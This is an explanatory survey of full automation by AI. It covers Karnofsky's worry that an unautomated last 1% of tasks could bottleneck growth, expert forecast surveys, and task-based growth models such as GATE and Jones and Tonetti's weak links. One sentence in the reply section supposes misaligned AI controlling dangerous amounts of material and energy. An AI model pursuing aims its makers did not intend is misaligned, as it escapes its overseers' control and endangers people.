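# Full automation by AI, and why Holden Karnofsky called it the weak point of his argument

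## What full automation means and why Karnofsky called it a weak point

Full automation means that AI, using robots for physical work, can do every task in a given set at least as well and as cheaply as people can. The set may be all paid work, all work that a person could do at a computer, or all research. Economists and AI researchers study this scenario because some of them expect it to make economic growth and scientific discovery far faster than anything on record. Much of their disagreement is about whether automating 99% of the work would bring nearly all of that speed-up or only a small part of it.

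In this literature, a task is a unit of work smaller than a job. A pharmacologist's job includes reading papers, choosing a compound, making it, giving it to mice, analysing the results and writing to a regulator, and AI can take over some of these tasks and not others. A bottleneck is a slow or unautomated task that limits total output no matter how much of the other work gets done. If software reads the papers and picks a compound in a minute but the mouse experiments still take six months, the project takes at least six months. A thousand more candidate compounds would not help much either, unless someone could test them. Some unautomated tasks don't limit output in this way, because people can drop them or work around them. How much the remaining 1% of tasks matters therefore depends on whether anything else can substitute for them.

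### Which tasks, and whether AI can do them or does them

Writers differ on which tasks full automation covers. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2021 was co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was mainly concerned with science. In *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series on his blog Cold Takes, he used the name PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI able to do everything people now do to advance science and technology. Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation, counts only cognitive tasks. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh count all tasks humans can perform. Epoch AI, a research group that models AI progress, counts all labour tasks, and Mechanize, a startup that has made full automation its business goal, counts all paid work.

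| Who | Set of tasks | Physical work included? | Capability or deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | Everything needed to advance science and technology (PASTA) | Yes, where research needs it | Capability, though his argument also needs deployment |
| Davidson | 100% of cognitive tasks | No | Capability |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks humans can perform | Yes | Capability |
| Epoch AI | All labour tasks | Yes | Capability: a task counts once AI can do it |
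| Mechanize | All paid work | Yes, as the eventual aim | Deployment |

An AI that met Davidson's standard might be able to design a factory but not do the physical work of building it. His 100% automation requires less than Korinek and Suh's, so anyone who treats the two as the same will overestimate what such an AI could do.

The last column separates capability (what AI could do if people used it) from deployment (what people use it for). Deployment can lag capability by years. A hospital might own software that reads scans as well as its radiologists do, but still have a radiologist sign every report because the law requires it or patients want it. Reading those scans would count as automated under capability but not under deployment.

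### The argument and the missing 1%

In the eleven-post series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate science and technology could set off a runaway acceleration in growth and discovery. He puts the chance of such "transformative" AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Humans as we know them might then stop being the main force in world events, and whatever replaced them could spread through the galaxy and remain stable for billions of years. The people alive during the transition would have the last chance to shape it, so this century could be the most important of all.

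In *Weak point in “most important century”* (28 October 2021), written after the first criticisms had come in, Karnofsky named what he then thought was the weakest part of his argument. He still believed that if AI could automate literally everything needed for scientific and technological progress, the consequences he had described would follow. He was much less sure what would happen if AI could automate only some of it. AI might automate 99% of what progress needs, but the remaining 1% might then become a bottleneck, leading to far less growth.

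He gave examples of what the 1% might be. AI systems might propose experiments but have no way to run them. They might run experiments but fail to get regulatory clearance. Or they might match people intellectually but be unable to do some key task in practice because people do not instinctively trust them. The post lists these gaps together, but only the first is a gap in capability, which better robots would narrow. Clearance and trust are obstacles to deployment, and a more intelligent model may do little to remove them.

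Academics' use of chatbots already shows something like the first division of labour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one, and after about a third of all requests, scientists returned to the output to clarify, check or revise it. In the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, yet they too warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Their evidence covers only how AI is deployed, and only through one chat product, where bench work would hardly appear whether people or machines did it.

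Karnofsky's last worry is that even if AI did everything human researchers do, it would still have to wait for the results of real-world experiments, which could slow it down a lot. A crop trial, for example, takes a season no matter who runs it. This fits a little awkwardly with the conditional he started from, because research could be fully automated and progress could still be slow. If the worry is right, full automation would not quite be enough for fast progress, which would also require faster experiments, more experiments run in parallel, or ways to learn more from each one.

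### What the surveyed experts had in mind

The series also relied on surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky wrote that machines that literally met this description should be enough to cause a productivity explosion. But the respondents might have pictured slightly less capable machines. If so, their dates were for AI that would have a much smaller effect than the AI in his argument.

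There is data to test this on, because AI Impacts, the research group behind the best-known of these surveys, has put the question in two ways. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report on the round of October 2023, which drew 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both ask about capability. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two milestones ought to fall close together. In every round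 they have fallen more than sixty years apart:

| Survey round | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Picturing such an occupation probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations. Smaller changes in format also affect the answers. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability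 put a 50% chance of automating every task 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

This is fairly strong support for Karnofsky's premise. If the respondents had kept the literal definitions in mind, the two dates should have nearly matched. They do not, so some other picture of the AI must have strongly influenced the answers. The gap does not show which date is right, and that matters a good deal for his argument. When Karnofsky wrote, the latest AI Impacts figures were from 2016. The date for every task, 2061, was almost exactly his own even-odds date of 2060, but the date for all occupations, 2136, was well outside the century he was writing about. His forecast rested mainly on "biological anchors", a method that estimates how much computing power a human-level model would need by comparison with the brain. It could therefore stand without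 the surveys, but it loses the experts' support if the later date is right.

Other answers in the 2023 round support this. Respondents were asked to imagine that machines already did every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the probability of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Anyone who accepts Karnofsky's conditional will find 20% very low. Either respondents imagined machines doing less than every task, or they expected slow experiments and slow institutions to hold back progress anyway, and Karnofsky lists both possibilities among his worries.

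Specialists also loosen "every" to "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and the AI Impacts question was much stricter.

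The 2023 dates are now old, and AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result still awaited formal validation when Todd wrote in October. Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress and found that researchers, professional forecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Mainly the heads of AI companies had expected faster progress, and they were only slightly off. The survey dates are therefore probably all too late. Correcting them would make the dates in both columns of the table earlier, but it would not explain why the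 columns differ.

Some newer surveys avoid the problem by explicitly asking about less than full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines "artificial general intelligence" as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the likely year if so. This is a clear enough forecast of near-full automation of desk work, but it doesn't cover physical work or when AI would be able to do the last tenth of the desk tasks.

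*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found a split similar to the one between tasks and occupations. In the survey, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and a little over half. The questions are not equivalent, and many American jobs are physical. Still, people in both groups seem more willing to believe that AI could make a major discovery than that it could do most of their ordinary work.

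### The reply: a smaller set of activities

Karnofsky called the objection "about right as stated" and agreed that his conclusions need extreme levels of automation. People could still do a small, limited set of tasks, but any more would slow everything down. He replied that automation this extreme need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels for energy, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes to build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each of these helps to make more of the others, and the feedback could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, whether or not fields such as hairdressing and law were automated.

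The reply does make many of the objection's examples irrelevant. This loop could still exist if patients insisted on human doctors and courts on human judges, and drug regulators would have no say in it.

The remaining activities must still be fully automated, however, and they include more than the list suggests. "Computers" stands for chip factories, the machines inside them, the purified chemicals those machines use, and the suppliers of all three. If robots can do everything in that chain except maintain one kind of machine, the loop can run only as fast as people can maintain that machine. Most of the chain is also physical work, so AI that only met Davidson's cognitive standard would not fully automate it. Other sources of delay also remain, since mines need permits, new factories take time to build, and improved solar cells need testing outdoors. Karnofsky has usefully reduced the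 number of places where a bottleneck could occur, but he has not shown that the remaining places are free of one.

Karnofsky named two possible results of the loop. One is misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, in control of dangerous amounts of material and energy. The need for clearance and trust might restrain such a system less than it restrains a law-abiding company, but the system would still need the mines and factories. The other is digital people, minds that run on computers. He added that this would require AI to learn neuroscience through virtual experiments, get much more out of real ones, or find some other route to the necessary insight. This brings back the problem of slow experiments, which are especially hard to avoid in neuroscience.

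Forecasters have since put a date on automating a still narrower set of activities, AI research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The group moved its forecasts earlier after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The definition compares machines alone with people alone, so a company could meet it while people working with AI still did better than either. And since AI research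 happens largely on computers, automating it would still leave physical work, such as building robots and mining, to be automated.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not spelled out how each activity, including running experiments and waiting for them to finish, could become fast or automatic. He did not think he had shown thoroughly, or in a way that would convince a sceptic, that AI could cause explosive acceleration without running into bottlenecks. He believed closer study would support his view, partly because the set of activities AI would need to automate was small and partly because he had talked to many people and judged who seemed well informed. He admitted that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could take over. The collected edition of the series includes the post as an appendix, and in its roadmap he repeats that he "could have done more" on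 how complete the automation must be.

He also hoped that someone else would eventually examine the question more closely. Much of that work has come from economists and modellers. One of them, Davidson, built a model at Open Philanthropy of the period between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

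## What economic models predict as AI approaches every task

Economists who model full automation usually treat total output as the combination of a great many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, combine the tasks with this formula, and the other models in this section use close relatives of it:

Y = A[∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

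Y is total output and A is the general level of productivity. The letter i labels tasks by complexity, from the simplest upwards, and y(i) is the amount of task i done. Φ(i) is the share of all tasks with complexity up to i, so the integral adds up the contributions of all tasks, weighting each level of complexity by its share of tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The outer exponent reverses the inner one, so doubling the amount of every task doubles output.

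When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes a harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest numbers. Suppose machines do 100 units of each of half the tasks, and people do 1 unit of each of the other half. The ordinary average is 50.5, but with A set to 1, output is only about 1.98. If the machines did a million units of each of their tasks, output would still be just under 2.

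Korinek and Suh set σ below 1 because they think tasks are complements. The tasks they have in mind are very small. Teaching economics, for instance, includes planning a lecture, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces whether they follow, and a teacher who skips the planning can't make up for it with more slides. There is less evidence for any particular value of σ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, which they trace to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, not for individual tasks. They note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1, and that the economists Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

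### Why full automation speeds up growth

As long as people have to do some of the tasks, adding machines can raise output only up to a limit. If σ is 0.5 and machines can do half the tasks, even an infinite number of machines raises output to only four times what people would produce alone. With three quarters of tasks automated, the limit is 16 times, and with 99% it is 10,000 times, if everyone moves into the remaining 1% of tasks. The limit disappears only at 100%, when the formula reduces to Y = A(K + L), where K is the stock of machines and other capital and L is the amount of labour. Doubling a large stock of machines then nearly doubles output.

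This matters for growth because investment can multiply machines but not workers, as Trammell and Korinek explain in their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). Machines currently accumulate much faster than workers, so sustained growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, this technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, their stock would grow exponentially even if technology stood still. If technology also improved, the growth rate would keep rising, so the stock might double in the first year and triple in the second.

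Machines may not need to do every task in the economy for this to begin. The loop in Karnofsky's reply to the bottleneck objection works in these models because machines that can do all the work of making more machines can multiply exponentially. But if people and machines are complements in making the things consumers buy, consumption can grow only as fast as human workers become more productive. Such an economy could have explosive growth in mines, solar panels and computers without a similar rise in living standards.

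The effect of automating research alone is less certain. In the model Trammell and Korinek mostly use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × R^λ, where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. β measures how much harder each further advance becomes, and λ measures how much is gained by adding researchers who work in parallel. If machines took over research but not production, technology would grow explosively only if λ were larger than β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β at about one third, which implies that automated research would bring a burst of rapid progress and then a slowdown. The ratio seems to be much higher in computing, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, so research on computers and AI might keep accelerating.

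In a less hopeful model, experiments have to follow one another, so technology has a maximum growth rate no matter how many automated researchers there are. This formalizes Karnofsky's worry about waiting for results. Even so, a temporary burst of research might be enough if it produced machines that could automate production, and Trammell and Korinek think it would at least bring such machines closer. They see no sign of the change in economic data so far, since growth is not rising and people and machines still complement each other. They add that this is weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, because models of runaway research predict very little warning.

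### How wages can fall before the last task

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it effortless. At any moment, machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has done.

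If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, the automation threshold eventually passes the hardest task and every task is automated. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, although their share keeps shrinking. In Korinek and Suh's account, new occupations do not change this because they recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, involves drafting, reading and judging, which people did long before chatbots.

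Automation can raise wages by increasing output, since plentiful machines take on more tasks, but it can also lower wages by crowding workers into the tasks that are left. As an example with both effects, suppose an economy has 1 unit of labour and 3 units of capital, both fixed, and that σ is 0.5 and A is 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
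| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

With half the tasks automated, the capital provides 6 units of each automated task and the workers provide 2 units of each remaining one. Output is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 3. Workers are scarce, so an extra worker is worth far more than an extra machine, and the wage peaks at this point. With 75% automated, machines and people each provide 4 units of each of their tasks. Workers are no longer scarcer than machines, so a worker earns the same as a machine. Output is a third higher than at the halfway point, but the wage has fallen by more than half.

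Automating the last quarter of the tasks then changes nothing, because there are no spare machines to do them. The final tasks limit output only in an economy with more capital. Investment therefore matters as much as automation, because building more machines makes workers scarce again and raises their wages.

Korinek and Suh add investment to the model and simulate several futures. In the one closest to the past century, AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise at roughly the same rate. Two others are based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess in 2023 that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about three years. In both cases, output eventually grows by 18% a year, and the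 wage ends at a little over a third of its starting level.

The 18% figure depends on assumptions about how patient savers are, how fast machines wear out and how much they produce, but not on how quickly AI automates the tasks. It assumes that machines produce half their own value each year. If they produced 30%, the same equation would give growth of 8%. The simulations are therefore better evidence that growth would speed up than of how fast it would become.

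Wages can also collapse without full automation. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail for people. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) concludes more generally that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. The revised abstract of Korinek and Suh also makes speed the main condition, stating that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. With the parameters from the 2024 version of that paper and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep growing as long as AI takes over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at about 9%.

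A society could also choose to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. In a variant of the 20-year simulation, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts to restrain automation in year 14. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of its potential output. Tasks that people keep by choice can limit output as much as tasks that machines can't do. The restraint might also be hard to maintain if, say, AI judges proved much fairer than human ones.

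Natural resources set a different kind of limit, because investment can't create more land or minerals. In Korinek and Suh's model, if such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even if AI takes over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy eventually stagnates. Trammell and Korinek are much less worried. They put the resource share of income below 5% and point out that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

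The predictions differ mainly because technology other than automation stays fixed in the first model and keeps improving in the second. With a resource share of 5% and machines doing all the work, each percentage point of technological progress would support about 20 points of growth, compared with about 1.5 when labour is the bottleneck. Resources would still limit growth, but far less than the need for workers does now.

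### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation threshold rises at a fixed rate. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate how fast AI would go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to performing all of them. A task counts if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year of making this a priority, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

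The driving force is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. The effective compute of the largest training run grows when developers spend more, chips deliver more computation per dollar, or algorithms improve. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

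He then estimated how long developers would take to cross that gap. A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave about 8 years, and a more careful simulation of human investment gave about 12. When he let AI speed up the design of chips and algorithms and enlarge the economy that pays for them, the time fell to about 5 years. Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about 3 years, and 80% of the results fell between 10 months and 12.5 years.

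If this is roughly right, AI would not stay at 99% of cognitive tasks for long, because that stage is only a small part of a three-year transition. But the estimate leaves out physical labour and delays in deploying AI. It also depends heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, which Davidson describes as a guess only weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology. The report's forecast is now mostly of historical interest, since its median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, but later models have kept its feedback loop between AI and the economy.

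### GATE: fast growth long before full automation

One of these is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built at Epoch AI. It has three modules:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
- The automation module turns effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do and a number of "digital workers" for each of those tasks. One digital worker is enough computing power to do as much of the task as one person.
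- The macroeconomic module combines people, digital workers and other capital into output, using the task formula with σ at about 0.6 by default.

Part of the output is then reinvested in AI development, which pays for more effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. It gradually becomes possible to multiply labour through investment, as it already is with machines.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth rises earlier in automation than they had expected. With the model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, Epoch AI's threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50–70% of tasks.

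Automating 30% of tasks can have such an effect even though the other 70% still need people. If everyone moves to those other tasks, unlimited digital workers on the first 30% can raise the economy's combined labour input about 2.5-fold. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20% a year. Growth would then fade unless AI took over more tasks, so an economy that stayed at 30% could not keep growing that fast.

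Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three added frictions. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less, investors think AI may never get past 30% of tasks, and workers can't move out of the tasks that AI takes over. Even with all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

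Korinek, Jones and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published, get a similar growth rate from a model without this loop. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They attach no probability to the scenario and leave out rapid advances in robotics. Faster research adds very little to growth by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold it back. Both models suggest that growth could become several times faster well before full automation, but neither is strong evidence for a particular number.

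GATE's numbers deserve particular caution. In its default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Investment is so high in the model because full automation would replace most of the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see, but do not settle on one. This investment drives much of the model's growth, so a mistake about it would also affect the growth figures.

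Physical work is another weak point in GATE, which ranks all tasks on one scale of complexity. In the model, an AI needs more computing power to fix a pipe than to write a letter, but it doesn't need a robot. This probably makes the later stages of automation too easy.

The model is also less informative about what happens near and after full automation. It holds technology outside AI constant, so AI never speeds up medicine or materials science. Models of this kind tend to predict that growth levels off once automation is complete, and in *GATE*, Erdil and colleagues say they would need to add research outside AI to find out whether that prediction holds. Leaving out this research makes the model conservative in one respect, but also means that GATE can't be used to test Karnofsky's claim about automated science.

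GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and this is the assumption that matters most for the missing 1%. Even when investors in the model fear that AI will stall at 30% of tasks, it always goes on to reach 100%. The fast growth at 30% or 50% therefore comes from an economy that is investing heavily in full automation and will reach it. GATE's published results do not show how fast an economy would grow if AI stopped for good at 99%.

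## Whether the last few tasks can hold back growth

The formula for combining tasks shows how much output would rise if automation stopped at 99%. If an economy has 100 equally important tasks and people do one unit of each, output is 1. Then AI makes 99 of the tasks free and unlimited, while people still do one unit of the last task. Output rises by a factor of 100^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, for example, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y across the tasks. For the 99 unlimited tasks, 1/y falls to zero, so the average falls from 1 to one hundredth and output rises 100-fold.

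The people who used to do the other 99 tasks could also move to the last one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if you automate 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans quotes the remark and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so has more time for a client's aims and strategy. If everyone in the 100-task economy moves to the last task and is equally good at it, output is 100 times larger again.

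| σ | Labour on the last task stays fixed | Everyone moves to the last task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3 times | 320 times |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.606 (GATE) | 1,200 times | 120,000 times |

Once the economy has made these gains, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the last task. Whether that amounts to the "far less growth" Karnofsky feared depends on σ, on how far workers can move between tasks, and on how long automation takes. A 7-fold gain spread over 50 years is growth of 4% a year, and a 720-fold gain over the same period is 14% a year. The right-hand column is an upper limit, since few people could retrain so completely and real machines need energy and materials.

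### The case for a low σ

The lowest values in the table come from Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford who call unautomated tasks "weak links". The March version of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), sets σ at 0.3 and warns that the numbers may still change. They start from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, citing a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and two other studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates also reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, which σ excludes. But an upper limit between 0.3 and 0.7 is compatible with both 0.2 and GATE's 0.606, and the table shows how much the results differ between those two values.

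Their other evidence is that the share of income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to explain past growth. In it, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes exactly as cheap as a worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They estimate that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost.

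These figures depend on what share of tasks machines did in each decade. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far each was automated at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, when workers still earned 58% of the income. In recent decades, machines took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

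In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In the March version, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The historical result could be right, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily until someone has measured automation in another way.

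### Infinite software, and infinite thought

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI made one part of the economy infinitely productive overnight. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They put all cognitive labour at a third of output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, but by only 18% if σ is 0.3.

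These results correspond to the middle column of the table, because the calculation assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If all the cognitive workers moved to physical work and were as good at it as the existing workers, the same formula would give a gain of about 48% at σ = 0.3. That is still small for an economy with unlimited free cognitive work, but it is well over twice the gain without the move.

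Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) has brought a similar figure to a wider audience. Jones argues that growth can speed up a great deal only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, for instance, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In one of the essay's calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That result fits σ = 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35%, and at 0.5 output would double.

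Jones adds that weak links do not slow harm in the same way. A chain fails when one link breaks, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab could do great damage long before AI had automated most other tasks.

### Three endings and two speeds

In the simulations, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run a slower version, in which machines improve at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and a faster one, in which machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in the computer industry. Each version has three scenarios. Under full automation, machines eventually do every task. Under asymptotic automation, the share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Under incomplete automation, people keep 3% of tasks for ever.

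| | Slower: like private business | Faster: like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in the coming decades | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Full automation | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Asymptotic automation | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth also explodes |
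| Incomplete automation | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | The same |

Infinite income is a product of the mathematics, since the model has no limits on land, energy or materials. The date when the model reaches it is best read as a date by which growth would have become extremely fast.

In the slower version, the three paths look almost the same for 75 years, whether or not people keep the last 3% of tasks. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Knowing which path was correct would be of little use to a government planning for the next few decades. In the faster version, the difference between the paths matters within the lifetime of most people now alive.

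Even if automation stays incomplete, the model's formulas imply a large rise in income. Reducing the human share of tasks from today's 19% to 3%, and letting machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, would raise income per person about 18-fold before growth faded to 0.5%. That is the rate at which the model assumes people improve at their own tasks, and Jones and Tonetti say they chose it by introspection.

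Whether growth explodes in the asymptotic case depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The slower version has an x of 1.7% and a Φ of about 0.95, and the faster one has an x of about 4% and a Φ of about 2. The historical economy is therefore only just below the threshold. With σ at 0.5 and nothing else changed, the slower version would also cross it, at about 1.3. A modest error in σ or in ChatGPT's estimates could thus change the very long-run prediction completely, although growth would still take decades to pick up.

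In a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones showed newer runs in which growth reaches 13% in the faster version, now named "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date for that figure and 0.2 as the new value of σ. Growth is faster than in the earlier runs even though σ is lower, presumably because other parts of the calibration changed too.

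### Objections to the slow path

The same blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post's main argument is that σ matters only while the weak links are human labour. If robots can do general physical work by about 2030, people stop being the scarce input, and growth depends on things like energy. This follows from the model, since full automation removes the human bottleneck whatever σ is. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it rests largely on Bayesian Investor's assumption that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

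Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes five criticisms of the January version:

- Inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, but in the model new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern.
- The model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI.
- Its parameters come from decades of past data, and AI may change them, for example by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work.
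- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment.
- People and machines never do a task together, so better tools can't make people better at the last tasks.

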